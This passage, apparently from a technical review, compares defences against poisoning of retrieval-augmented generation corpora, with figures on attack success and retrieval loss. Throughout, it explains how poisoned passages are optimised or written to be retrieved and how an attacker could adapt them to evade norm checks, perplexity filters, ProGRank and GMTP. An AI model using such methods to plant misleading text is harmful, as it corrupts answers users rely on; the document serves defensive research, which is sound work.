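If the defender joined the raw text, a single poisoned fragment would be enough to corrupt a majority of the combinations. RAGPart tolerates two poisoned fragments. To tolerate three with k = 3, it would need at least seven fragments per document, and shorter fragments make search results worse. In one test, going from five fragments to ten reduced the share of questions for which the retriever found a correct document from 60% to 45%.

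The condition is stricter when the attacker inserts several documents. With n poisoned documents, each must win fewer than 1/(n + 1) of the averages. PoisonedRAG inserts five by default, so each must win at most one average in ten, but a document with two poisoned fragments wins three. RAGPart might still work in that case, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Pathmanathan and colleagues don't claim a guarantee. Voting schemes can give one when the vote settles a single decision, but a RAG system passes on several documents, and a poisoned one can be among them without ranking first.

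### What it costs to re-embed a corpus

The Natural Questions corpus has 2,681,468 documents. With N = 5 and k = 3, RAGPart would make about 13.4 million fragment embeddings and ten indexes containing 26.8 million averaged vectors in total.

Embedding takes less computation than these numbers suggest. Each fragment is a fifth of a document, so the retriever processes about as much text as it did when building the original index. Computing the averages adds very little. Joining the raw text instead would require ten embeddings of three-fifths of a document each, or six times as much text.

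Storage grows more, from about 8.2 gigabytes for one index to 82 for ten, assuming 768-entry embeddings with four bytes per entry. Every question requires ten searches instead of one, although these can run in parallel. Every new document requires five embedding calls and ten insertions.

### How RAGMask works

RAGMask leaves the index as it is. It retrieves more candidates than the generator needs, then masks each candidate one segment at a time and measures its similarity to the question. If masking a segment lowers the similarity by more than a set margin, δ, RAGMask discards that segment. It then re-ranks the candidates by their remaining text.

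Suppose a user asks which phone has the best battery. The candidate documents include a genuine phone review and an umbrella advertisement with that question pasted in front. Each has 40 tokens, the mask covers ten tokens, and the margin is 0.05.

| Text embedded | Similarity of the advertisement | Similarity of the review |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Without segment 1 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
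| Without segment 2 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Without segment 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Without segment 4 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| After discarding segments | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The advertisement loses its first segment, which contained the question, and falls behind the review. But the review also loses a segment, perhaps the one that discusses the battery. With a margin of 0.01, the review would lose three of its four segments. RAGMask penalises any document whose relevance is concentrated in one place, including some legitimate ones.

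An ordinary search needs one embedding call, for the question. RAGMask adds more calls while the user waits. If it examines 20 candidates of 120 tokens each with a ten-token mask, it needs 12 extra calls per candidate, or 240 in all, plus up to 20 more to score the trimmed documents.

### Tests on four retrievers

Pathmanathan and colleagues tested both defences on Natural Questions and FiQA, a set of financial questions, with the retrievers Contriever, ANCE, Multilingual E5 and GTE Large. They counted an attack as successful if the retriever returned the poison, so the results don't measure how often the poison changed the generator's answer.

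Pathmanathan and colleagues used four attacks. Two use HotFlip, one keeping the optimised tokens together and the other spreading them through the document. A third inserts the target question as plain text. The fourth, AdvRAGgen, is a language model they trained to stress-test their own defences. It rewrites an irrelevant document so that the retriever will return it for a chosen question. Training rewarded the model for preserving the document's original meaning and for raising its similarity to the question in Contriever's embedding space. It also penalised the model for copying the question's wording, which it had otherwise learned to do.

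The table gives attack success averaged over the four retrievers, with N = 5 and k = 3 for RAGPart.

| Attack | Natural Questions, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 44% | 0% | 3% | 54% | 0% | 1% |
| HotFlip, spread out | 40% | 3% | 6% | 53% | 2% | 3% |
| Question inserted | 71% | 1% | 6% | 63% | 1% | 3% |
| AdvRAGgen | 80% | 5% | 7% | 90% | 9% | 6% |

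AdvRAGgen was the strongest attack against an undefended system, and it transferred well to retrievers it had not trained on. Without a defence, it succeeded on 95% of FiQA questions with Multilingual E5. RAGPart reduced that to 14% and RAGMask to 7%.

The HotFlip attacks were weak even without a defence, because Pathmanathan and colleagues limited them to 30 iterations to save computing time. With Multilingual E5 on Natural Questions, HotFlip succeeded only 18% of the time. When they ran it for 100 iterations in a smaller test, its success rate rose to 90% without a defence but stayed at 2% or less with either defence. This makes HotFlip's low success rates against the defences more convincing, although the longer attack was still optimised against the ordinary retriever and not adapted to the defences.

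Both defences also made ordinary search worse. The next table shows how often the retriever found a correct document when there was no attack.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask | FiQA, no defence | RAGPart | RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 58% | 36% | 41% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 33% | 17% | 20% |
| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 79% | 60% | 67% |
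| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 64% | 43% | 47% |

RAGPart lowered the retriever's success on Natural Questions by an average of 25 percentage points, and RAGMask lowered it by 13, though Pathmanathan and colleagues call the loss minimal. With ANCE as the retriever, RAGPart reduced success by two thirds. An operator who faces few attacks could easily lose more correct answers to RAGPart than to poisoning. Short fragments probably account for some of the loss. A fifth of a hundred-word passage is 20 words, which may refer to "the company" without naming it.

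Two comparisons help separate the effects of splitting, averaging and voting. When Pathmanathan and colleagues searched the five fragments separately, without averaging (k = 1), attacks succeeded about as rarely as with k = 3, but the retriever found fewer correct documents (43% instead of 49% on Natural Questions). When they joined the fragments' raw text instead of averaging, and kept the vote, AdvRAGgen succeeded on 65% of FiQA questions, compared with 9% against RAGPart. This agrees with the explanation that joining text preserves the poison's similarity to the question. Averaging therefore lets RAGPart use larger portions of each document without making attacks much more successful.

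RAGMask's results depend heavily on the margin. In a FiQA test with a ten-token mask, a margin of 0.01 limited AdvRAGgen's success rate to 7%, and the retriever found a correct document for 66% of questions, compared with 74% without a defence. These figures were 28% and 73% at a margin of 0.05, and 49% and 74% at 0.1. RAGMask needs no clean corpus to run, but a defender can't choose a sensible margin without some example questions and, ideally, some poison to test it on. The range of similarity scores also varies between retrievers, so a margin chosen for one may not suit another.

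### Perplexity filters and paraphrasing

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared their defences with two simpler ones. The first measures perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model. Clean Natural Questions documents had a perplexity of 143. HotFlip poison scored 989 when written for Contriever and 5,726 when written for ANCE, so a filter would easily catch both. But documents with an inserted question scored 119 and AdvRAGgen's scored 74, so the filter would be less likely to flag them than clean text. HotFlip poison written for Multilingual E5 also scored below clean text, at 113.

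The second uses Llama 3.3 70B to paraphrase documents before retrieval, to try to remove the words that raise their similarity to the query. This worked against HotFlip but not against the inserted question or AdvRAGgen, presumably because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning that made the document similar. It also takes a lot of computation. Zou and colleagues had tested paraphrasing the user's question instead, because they thought rewriting a whole corpus would take too much.

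### From retrieved poison to wrong answers

Retrieval tests can overstate the harm an attack does. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) reports an attack on the chat application OpenWebUI, whose corpus contained the seven Harry Potter books and ten poisoned passages disparaging Harry. The application retrieved poisoned text for 65% of 20 test questions, but only 35% of the answers became negative about him.

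Dahal and Xiong found that some defences introduced the attacker's answer where the undefended system had not given it. RAGPart and RAGMask change which clean documents reach the generator as well as which poisoned ones do. If the correct passage drops out and one poisoned passage remains, the answer may be worse than without the defence. Retrieval figures alone can't show how often this happens.

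### When the poison fills the document

RAGPart's calculations assume that the poison occupies one or two fragments out of five, but the attacker writes the document and chooses its length. A PoisonedRAG text consists of the question and a passage of about 30 words, so each fragment would have about eight words, and the question alone could fill one or two of them. An attacker could also repeat the question in different words throughout the text, so that every fragment and every average would score highly.

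Repetition should weaken RAGMask too. If two segments of the umbrella advertisement contain the question, masking one leaves the other in place. The similarity might fall only from 0.82 to 0.80, so a margin of 0.05 would keep both segments. The spread-out HotFlip attack doesn't test this, because it scatters its tokens without making any of them redundant.

Attackers already write poison that survives ordinary chunking. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* measures how much of a document's similarity its best chunk keeps. At the smallest chunk size, the best chunk of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept 32%, compared with 81% for the paper's own attack, which aims to put both relevant context and the false answer in every chunk. *Confundo* (2026) trains a language model to write poison that takes this splitting into account. Neither attack was tested against RAGPart, but both undermine its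 assumption that the rest of a poisoned document is harmless. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) also found that chunking did not weaken its attack, but this is weaker evidence because its 512-token chunks were far longer than RAGPart's fragments, and many of its documents fitted into a single chunk.

Some poisoned documents need no added text to be retrieved. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a document stating that Mount Everest is in Spain. It is as relevant to a question about Everest's location as a correct document, and the retriever cannot detect that it is false. They conclude that a defence against such documents belongs at the generation stage. This leaves a serious gap in retrieval-stage defences, since PoisonedRAG's generated passages often succeeded even without the question placed in front of them.

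RAGMask looks for words that influence a document's ranking, but a defence can also work at the generation stage and look for those that influence the answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's gradients to find such words and raises an alarm if the same ones recur across the retrieved documents. In one configuration, the detector caught 88% of PoisonedRAG attacks and wrongly flagged 13% of clean retrievals. But the false-alarm rate was 39% in a small test of 17 questions where at least three clean passages supported the correct answer. The detector needs access to the generator's weights, and it works only when several poisoned documents agree.

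### Would adaptive poison need a large norm?

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that poison designed to survive the averaging would need embeddings with unusually large norms, which a defender could detect. This is true of a single poisoned fragment when the retriever uses inner products. In the earlier example, the fragment scored 9 and the average scored 3. To bring the average back to 9, the fragment would have to score 27. Its vector already points in the same direction as the question's, so it would have to be three times as long.

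There is evidence that optimised poison exploits vector length. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, found that passages optimised against Contriever had very large norms. Capping every passage's norm at 1.75 cut attack success from 99.4% to 0.6%, while retrieval accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. The effect varies between retrievers. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) found that norms were clearly raised with Contriever but only slightly with Dragon+. Attackers can also accept less success in exchange for shorter vectors. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested a norm filter on a version of Contriever, and an attack that penalised long vectors still placed poison in the top ten for 9.6% of questions.

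The attack that Zhong and colleagues studied also had a particular need for long embedding vectors. Each passage had to be retrieved for many different questions, and a longer vector helps to compensate for not pointing towards all of them. They warn that poison aimed at a narrower set of questions may not have unusual norms. An attacker who knows the question can point the embedding straight at it and put similar text in every fragment. If all five fragments score 9, every average of them also scores 9, without longer vectors.

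Many retrievers normalise their embeddings to length 1, so a norm check on them detects nothing. The attacker can't use long vectors either, but doesn't need them. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* tested five retrievers that use cosine similarity, and on each of them its poison ranked first for all 50 known questions. Each poisoned passage combined a fixed harmful statement with 100 optimised tokens, so the optimised part would probably fill most of RAGPart's fragments. The claim about norms therefore fails for normalised embeddings, where the limit on the attacker is how much of the document the poison can occupy.

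Normalisation can also undo some of RAGPart's dilution. Suppose a poisoned fragment has a similarity of 1 to the question, and two unrelated fragments are perpendicular to the question and to each other. The average of the three has an inner product of 0.33 with the question and a length of 0.58. If the database rescales the average to length 1, its score rises to 0.58. If a clean document has three fragments that each score 0.5 and have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, rescaling raises its score only from 0.5 to 0.54, so the poisoned document now ranks above it. An operator can avoid this by storing the averages at their original length and searching by inner product.

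### With a hosted embedding model

Both defences can run on a hosted service that returns only vectors. For RAGPart, the operator sends the fragments to the service, then computes the averages and builds the indexes itself. If the service charges by the amount of text, this costs about as much as embedding the corpus once more. RAGPart would not work with a service that also runs the search and returns only passages, because the operator could not supply the averaged vectors.

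RAGMask is harder to run this way. The 260 calls in the earlier example would add a delay and a charge to every question, even if the service accepts them in batches. The operator may also have to delete words instead of masking them, because a hosted service may not accept the retriever's special mask token. A norm check remains possible only if the service returns unnormalised vectors.

The operator could instead run RAGMask on its own machines with a surrogate retriever, and the experiments on transfer suggest that this might work. Zhong and colleagues found that their optimised poison almost never worked on a different retriever, so a surrogate would probably rank it low even before masking. AdvRAGgen's fluent poison did transfer, so a surrogate would probably score it as similar to the question too, and masking could then show which segments caused the high score. But if the surrogate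 is a weaker retriever than the hosted model, re-ranking with it would make ordinary search results worse.

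## Using the retriever's weights: ProGRank, GMTP and adversarial training

An operator that runs its own retriever can compute gradients and retrain the model, as well as use it to turn text into vectors. Gradients measure how much the similarity score would change if a given number inside the model changed slightly. ProGRank uses them to find passages whose similarity to the question is unstable. GMTP uses them to find the words that most affect a passage's similarity, then checks whether those words fit their context. Adversarial training retrains the retriever to rank poisoned passages lower.

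| Defence | Access to the retriever | Data |
|---|---|---|
| ProGRank | Gradients for one internal module | None to run, but examples of attacks help to choose its settings |
| GMTP | Gradients for each token of a passage | About 1,000 clean documents |
| Adversarial training | All the weights, and the means to retrain them | Questions paired with correct passages and with false rewrites of them |

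### How ProGRank works

Like RAGPart and RAGMask, *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) relies on the fact that poisoned passages tend to rank where they do because of a small part of their text. It tests for this by randomly perturbing each passage and measuring how stable the retriever's response is.

ProGRank takes the following steps for each candidate passage:

1. It hides 10% of the passage's tokens at random and switches on the retriever's dropout, which sets some of the model's internal values to zero.
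2. It computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to one LayerNorm module, a component that rescales the values passing through a layer.
3. It repeats both steps R times (20 in the main tests) with new random choices.
4. It lowers the passage's score according to how much the gradients disagree.

In a retriever with 768-entry embeddings, a LayerNorm module has 1,536 learned parameters, so the gradients are small enough to compare easily. If gᵣ is the gradient in run r, their consistency is

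Rep = ‖(1/R) Σᵣ gᵣ‖ / √((1/R) Σᵣ ‖gᵣ‖² + ε)

The numerator is the length of the average gradient. The denominator is the typical length of a single gradient, with a tiny constant ε to prevent division by zero. Identical gradients give a consistency of 1, and gradients that cancel out give 0. The first penalty is −log(Rep).

A second penalty, dispersion risk, depends on the runs whose gradients are furthest from the average. ProGRank divides each gradient's distance from the average gradient by the length of the average gradient to get a deviation devᵣ, then converts this to a stability score cᵣ = exp(−4 devᵣ). It takes the 10th percentile of these scores, c, computes −log(c)/c, and compresses the result so that the penalty never exceeds 6.

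Suppose there are two runs, and gradients have two entries instead of 1,536.

| Gradients | Average | Consistency | Consistency penalty | Dispersion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing: (2, 0) and (2, 1) | (2, 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.8 |
| Opposed: (2, 0) and (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.90 | 6.0 |

If a single token supplies the whole gradient and the perturbation removes its effect in 3 of 20 runs, the consistency is still 0.92, a penalty of only 0.08. But the dispersion penalty is 5.8, because the 10th percentile falls among the three unusual runs. This may explain why, in Yin and colleagues' tests, removing the dispersion penalty weakened ProGRank more than removing the consistency penalty did.

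ProGRank multiplies the sum of the penalties by a weight and subtracts the result from the passage's cosine similarity. The weight is a sigmoid function of the gap between that similarity and a reference value near the top of the ranking. Yin and colleagues intend the weight to be near 1 for high-ranking passages and near 0 for the rest, but cosine similarities usually differ by only a few tenths, which keeps it close to one half. With a reference value of 0.6, a poisoned passage with a similarity of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.55, and a clean one with 0.7 gets 0.52. If their gradients are those in the table, the poisoned passage's score falls to −3.0 and the clean one's to −0.3. The penalties affect these scores far more than the similarities do, so a relevant but unstable clean passage could easily rank below a less relevant one.

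### How much poison ProGRank demoted

Yin and colleagues tested ProGRank on 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. The retrievers were Contriever, DPR (which has separate encoders for questions and documents) and BGE (a newer general-purpose embedding model). For each question, they mixed the poison with 50 clean passages, so ProGRank reranked a small pool rather than a whole corpus. The attacks were LIAR-RAG, Joint-GCG and the white-box version of PoisonedRAG. All three optimise the poison's tokens against the retriever, and LIAR-RAG and Joint-GCG also optimise them against the generator.

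The poison hit rate is the share of questions with at least one poisoned passage in the top-k. At k = 50, ProGRank reduced it to around 30% on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and the effect was stronger on HotpotQA. This test is demanding because the pool contains 50 clean and five poisoned passages, so ProGRank avoided a hit only if it ranked all five poisoned passages below every clean one.

The next table gives results for the generator's answers with k = 5, averaged over the three attacks. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right string and not the attacker's. GRADA reranks passages using a graph of their similarities and does not need the retriever's gradients.

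| Dataset | Measure | No defence | ProGRank | GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Attack success | 91% | 0% | 8% |
| | Correct answers | 1% | 39% | 29% |
| Natural Questions | Attack success | 76% | 0% | 6% |
| | Correct answers | 17% | 38% | 57% |
| MS-MARCO | Attack success | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| | Correct answers | 8% | 45% | 43% |

ProGRank stopped more attacks than GRADA, but GRADA produced many more correct answers on Natural Questions. GRADA also took 0.9 seconds per question, compared with 4.7 for ProGRank. An operator with access to the weights may therefore gain little by using them.

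ProGRank also made some answers worse when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 0.44 to 0.30. A similar overlap measure on MS-MARCO fell from 0.24 to 0.20. On Natural Questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 17.5% to 22.5%, but the reported standard deviation was over 10 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues also ran versions of the three attacks designed to evade ProGRank. According to the judge, these succeeded on 1.6% of HotpotQA questions, 3.4% of Natural Questions and 1.9% of MS-MARCO. The results are encouraging for defence against optimised poison, but they don't show how well ProGRank works against an attacker who doesn't optimise tokens.

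### How GMTP works

GMTP (Gradient-based Masked Token Probability) looks for individual tokens that are out of place. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim et al., 2025) gives an example of PoisonedRAG text that begins "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading champaign" and ends with an ordinary sentence about school uniforms. The opening raises the text's similarity to a question about uniforms, but no reader could guess any of its words from the others.

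GMTP checks each retrieved document in four steps:

1. It computes the gradient of the similarity score with respect to each token's embedding, and selects up to ten tokens with the largest gradients.
2. It masks each selected token and has BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, estimate the probability of the original token.
3. It averages the five lowest probabilities, which gives the document's P-score.
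4. It removes the document if the P-score is below a threshold, and puts the next-ranked document in its place.

Averaging only the five lowest probabilities helps because some of the ten tokens may be ordinary words. Averaging fewer than five would remove more clean documents, since a rare name can be both important to the question and hard to predict.

Kim and colleagues set the threshold τ using clean documents. They sample 1,000 questions from the training data, average the P-scores of the questions' relevant documents, and multiply that average by a factor λ, which they set to 0.1. On Natural Questions with DPR, the average was 0.225, so τ was 0.0225. PoisonedRAG documents had an average P-score of about 0.0002.

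This threshold is much less sensitive to poison in the reference data than the percentile thresholds used for outlier detection. If 10% of the calibration documents were poisoned and had P-scores near zero, τ would fall by only 10%. Even if half were poisoned, τ would be about 0.011, more than fifty times the average P-score for PoisonedRAG. The calibration documents also don't have to be relevant to the sampled questions. When Kim and colleagues used random documents, GMTP still filtered at least 98% of the poison.

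### GMTP's results and costs

Kim and colleagues used 200 questions from each of the same three datasets and tested three attacks. PoisonedRAG targeted known questions with five documents each. Phantom and AdvDecoding used five documents to make the system refuse any question containing "iPhone". Phantom optimises its tokens with HotFlip, while AdvDecoding has a language model choose tokens that are both natural and similar to the target questions.

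With DPR and Contriever, GMTP removed at least 96% of the retrieved poison in every combination of attack and dataset. A perplexity filter was nearly perfect against PoisonedRAG and Phantom, but caught between 2% and 87% of AdvDecoding's documents. Examining the tokens that affect retrieval is evidently more informative than measuring the whole document's fluency. With Contriever, GMTP reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate at changing the answer from 84.5% to 4.5% on Natural Questions and from 69.5% to 5% on MS-MARCO.

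GMTP's reported false-positive rates were about 5% or lower, but they understate how much it harms retrieval when there is no poison. In clean tests on MS-MARCO, nDCG@10 fell by 23% to 33%. This metric measures how near the top of the first ten results the relevant documents appear, and it should have fallen by only about 5% if the wrongly blocked documents had been a random sample. GMTP seems to block relevant documents more often than other clean ones, perhaps because their high-gradient tokens are more often rare names and technical terms. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, the share of correct answers on MS-MARCO with Contriever as the retriever fell from 71% to 59.5% when no poison was present.

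GMTP did worse when Yin and colleagues compared it with ProGRank. Attacks succeeded on 2% to 9% of questions, and only 17% to 28% of answers were correct. But Yin and colleagues set λ to 1 instead of 0.1, and Kim and colleagues warn that using the unscaled average filters out too many relevant documents. The comparison probably understates GMTP's usefulness at its recommended setting.

### When the defender uses a surrogate retriever

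ProGRank has a variant for operators who cannot compute the deployed retriever's gradients. In this variant, a surrogate retriever supplies both the similarity scores and the gradients for reranking. Yin and colleagues do not report an experiment in which the surrogate differs from the deployed retriever, so they give no figure for how much protection is lost by using a surrogate.

The loss could be large for optimised poison. Poison optimised for one retriever rarely works on another, so a surrogate would probably give it a low similarity score, which helps the defender. But the gradients would no longer depend on the optimised tokens, so the poisoned passage might also appear stable and escape the penalties. Since the penalties can outweigh differences in similarity, the poison might still rank above clean passages. A direct test would write poison for Contriever, retrieve it with Contriever,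 and compute the defence scores with BGE.

GMTP should depend less on how closely the surrogate matches the deployed retriever, because only its first step uses the retriever, and BERT's probabilities stay the same whichever retriever selects the tokens. If a poisoned document contains 30 optimised tokens in a row and a passage of similar length, even a poor surrogate would probably select several of those tokens. It could easily miss them if there were only one or two. Kim and colleagues obtained good results with several retrievers, including ColBERT, which compares texts token by token, but they always used the deployed retriever's own gradients.

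### Adversarial training and RAGuard-ZKIP

Adversarial training adjusts the retriever's weights in advance, using examples of poisoned passages, so that it ranks them lower. It doesn't inspect passages when a question arrives. *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) combines this training with a second defence at the generation stage, the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP). The combined framework, RAGuard-ZKIP, is unrelated to the RAGuard filter of Cheng et al.

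Each training example consists of a question, a correct passage and a passage that should rank lower. In 30% of the examples, the lower passage is a false rewrite of the correct one, written by a language model. The rewrites add invented facts, reverse key facts or introduce faulty reasoning. In the other examples, it is a random clean passage. Training minimises

L = max(0, s(q, d⁻) − s(q, d⁺) + 0.2)

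where s is cosine similarity, d⁺ is the correct passage and d⁻ is the other one. If the correct passage scores 0.70 and the false rewrite 0.65, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the correct passage leads by at least 0.2.

The defender therefore needs many questions paired with passages known to be correct. The Natural Questions dataset here had 1,000 examples, 300 of them with poison. If an attacker had written some of the supposedly correct passages, training would teach the retriever to prefer those passages.

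After retraining, the operator also has to embed the whole corpus again, because the new document encoder produces different vectors. Kumar and colleagues suggest retraining periodically as new attacks appear, and the operator would have to rebuild the entire index each time.

### Results with and without ZKIP

The undefended comparison used a retriever trained only on clean examples. An attack counted as successful if the poison ranked above the correct passage and misled the generator. Kumar and colleagues included only questions for which the retriever returned poison, so the numbers are small.

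| Share of examples poisoned | Questions counted | Attacks that succeeded, clean training | Attacks that succeeded, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 2 (6.1%) | 3 (9.1%) |
| 10% | 69 | 7 (10.1%) | 5 (7.2%) |
| 20% | 139 | 4 (2.9%) | 9 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 190 | 10 (5.3%) | 13 (6.8%) |

Adversarial training helped only in the 10% condition, where attacks succeeded on two fewer questions than with clean training. Across all four conditions, 30 attacks succeeded with adversarial training and 23 with clean training. These results do not show an overall reduction, although Kumar and colleagues describe adversarial training as reducing attack success without eliminating it. On a medical corpus, the success rate was 0.7% with adversarial training and 0.8% without it.

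The adversarially trained retriever did find more correct passages. At 10% poisoning, it placed one in the top five for 32% of questions, compared with 26% for the other retriever. Kumar and colleagues warn that the adversarially trained retriever may have partly memorised which passages are relevant to the training questions.

The weak protection is unsurprising because a false rewrite has the same subject and many of the same words as the original. Kumar and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier to distinguish correct passages from rewrites, and it caught only about 22% of the Natural Questions poison. A retriever might learn patterns in the rewriting model's text or memorise particular facts, but neither would help much with a new false claim from a different writer.

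ZKIP uses the generator rather than the retriever's weights. It generates an answer from all k passages, then k more answers, leaving out a different passage each time. A passage is suspicious if leaving it out changes the answer's meaning or makes the generator more certain. ZKIP discards the most suspicious passage before generating the final answer. Measuring certainty requires the generator's token probabilities, and scoring five passages takes six generator calls.

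With ZKIP, no attacks succeeded at either poisoning level Kumar and colleagues tested, 10% and 30%. This was true with either retriever, so adversarial training added no measurable protection. But these experiments had at most one poisoned passage in the context. If several poisoned passages make the same false claim, removing one hardly changes the answer, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that ZKIP may then flag nothing.

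Yin and colleagues also tested an earlier version of RAGuard-ZKIP, set to remove one passage per question. PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned passages per question, still succeeded on 36% of HotpotQA questions, 29% of Natural Questions and 39% of MS-MARCO. The defence took 118 seconds per question, much longer than ProGRank, because it calls the generator repeatedly.

### What gradients reveal about fluent poison

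Yin and colleagues present ProGRank as a defence against optimised poison whose similarity to the query depends on a few fragile features. They do not claim that all poisoned passages are unstable, and fluent poison may not depend on such features. If an attacker pastes a nine-word question in front of a false passage, hiding 10% of the tokens removes about one word of the question per run, and the remaining words still match. RAGMask is better suited to this case because it hides whole segments.

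GMTP has a similar limitation. Kim and colleagues say it may struggle with naturally written false documents, and they did not test any. In their closest experiment, they reduced the number of optimised tokens in PoisonedRAG documents. The table gives the results for 1,000 poisoned documents written for Natural Questions, with DPR as the retriever. The last column is the number retrieved multiplied by the share that GMTP did not filter.

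| Optimised tokens per document | Poisoned documents retrieved | Share filtered by GMTP | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | about 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | about 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | about 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

Using fewer optimised tokens made the poison harder to retrieve, but it reduced detection by more, so an attacker would do better against GMTP with one optimised token than with thirty.

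It is less clear why GMTP caught half of the documents with only one. GMTP averages five probabilities, so even if one is zero, the other four must average less than 2.8% for the P-score to fall below the threshold. Other tokens in these passages must have been improbable too, perhaps the false names and dates. GMTP may therefore catch some fluent poison, but a pasted question could make it less effective, because BERT can often recover a masked word that appears in both the question and the false passage.

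Perplexity filters also have trouble with small, careful edits. *CamoDocs* (2026) presents an attack that changes few tokens and uses a coherence filter to keep the text natural. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time against a perplexity filter with a threshold high enough to avoid blocking benign documents.

### An attacker with the same weights

An attacker who has the retriever can calculate ProGRank's penalties before inserting a passage. The attacker could then choose each replacement token by its effect on the final defended score instead of on similarity alone. HotFlip with 30 iterations and 100 candidate tokens per iteration would require 3,000 scores. At 20 gradients per score, that is 60,000 gradient calculations per passage, which is feasible for a small retriever. The random perturbations offer little protection, because the attacker can average over many random draws.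 Yin and colleagues' adaptive tests suggest that it is difficult to optimise poison to be both similar and stable, but an attacker can also run the same calculation on several fluent drafts and keep the best.

An attacker could try to evade GMTP by downloading BERT and rejecting any token with a low masked probability. AdvDecoding already favours natural text, yet most of its documents had P-scores below 0.001. Kim and colleagues suspect that the need for high similarity forces AdvDecoding to use improbable tokens. However, its documents had to match every question containing "iPhone". An attacker who knows the exact question can raise similarity by using the question's own words, which are already natural.

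Kumar and colleagues exclude white-box gradient attacks from their threat model and expect adversarial training to provide "at most partial defense" against them. An attacker with the retrained weights could run HotFlip on them as easily as on the originals. The operator can keep the retrained weights private, unlike those of an unmodified open retriever. But an attacker could still write poison for the public model that training started from, and three epochs of fine-tuning may leave the two models similar enough for that poison to work on both.

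## Filtering retrieved passages without access to the retriever

A company that rents a hosted search service may receive only the text of the retrieved passages. It cannot retrain the retriever or compute its gradients, but it can compare the passages with one another before the generator reads them. Most defences of this kind look for similar passages, since the texts an attacker inserts for one question tend to resemble one another. On MS-MARCO, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* measured an average cosine similarity of 0.98 among poisoned passages and 0.31 among benign ones.

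These filters work with any retriever because they use a separate embedding model that the defender runs. But they depend on the assumptions that poisoned passages come in groups and don't fill the whole retrieved set. An attacker who inserts only one document violates the first assumption, and PoisonedRAG's default attack often violates the second.

### How TrustRAG works

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) assumes a strong attacker who can access the database, the retriever and the weights of open generators. Its two-stage defence needs only an embedding model and a generator that can answer a few extra prompts.

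The first stage embeds the retrieved passages and splits them into two clusters with K-means, which assigns each passage to the nearer of two centres. It then uses cosine similarity and ROUGE-L to check whether a cluster is suspiciously uniform. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in two texts and compares its length with theirs. For example, all seven words of "The bridge was designed by Ada Holm" appear in order in the nine-word "Records show the bridge was designed by Ada Holm", so their ROUGE-L score is 0.875.

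In a later workshop version, Zhou, Lee and colleagues give the thresholds as 0.85 for cosine similarity and 0.25 for ROUGE-L. Moving either threshold by 0.05 changed detection very little. The word-overlap check protects clean passages because K-means always produces two clusters, even when there is nothing to separate.

The second stage uses the generator:

1. The generator writes a short document answering the question from its own knowledge.
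2. It compares this document with the remaining passages, groups those that agree, and discards those that seem irrelevant or malicious.
3. It chooses between its own knowledge and the retrieved information, and answers from the one it considers more reliable.

This takes three generator calls instead of one and roughly doubles the running time.

### How RAGDefender works

RAGDefender, the filter presented in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, makes no generator calls and runs without a GPU. It estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then removes that many.

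For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender splits the retrieved passages into two clusters by repeatedly merging the closest groups. It then picks out the five most distinctive words in the retrieved set using TF-IDF, which favours words that are frequent in a passage but uncommon across the set. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of these words, RAGDefender treats the larger cluster as poisoned; otherwise, it treats the smaller one as poisoned. The size of the chosen cluster is N, the estimated number of poisoned passages.

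RAGDefender does not simply delete that cluster, because a clean passage may have ended up in it. Instead, it lists the most similar pairs of passages in the whole set, taking as many pairs as N passages can form, or one pair if N is 1. Each passage's score is

fᵢ = Σ sim(rᵢ, rⱼ)²

where the sum covers the listed pairs that include passage rᵢ. (A negative similarity would count against the passage.) RAGDefender removes the N passages with the highest scores.

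In a test on Natural Questions with six poisoned passages for every clean one, attacks succeeded 34% of the time with only the clustering step, 52% with only the pair-scoring step, and 5% with both.

RAGDefender uses a different estimate for questions that need several passages, because the clean passages can be about quite different things. It counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the others are both above the corresponding values for the whole set.

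### GuardRAG's group-level analysis

*GuardRAG* retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five and removes near-duplicates. It then measures each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets the clustering threshold at the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive distances. Of the clusters with at least three passages, it removes the one that scores highest for relevance to the question, size and compactness.

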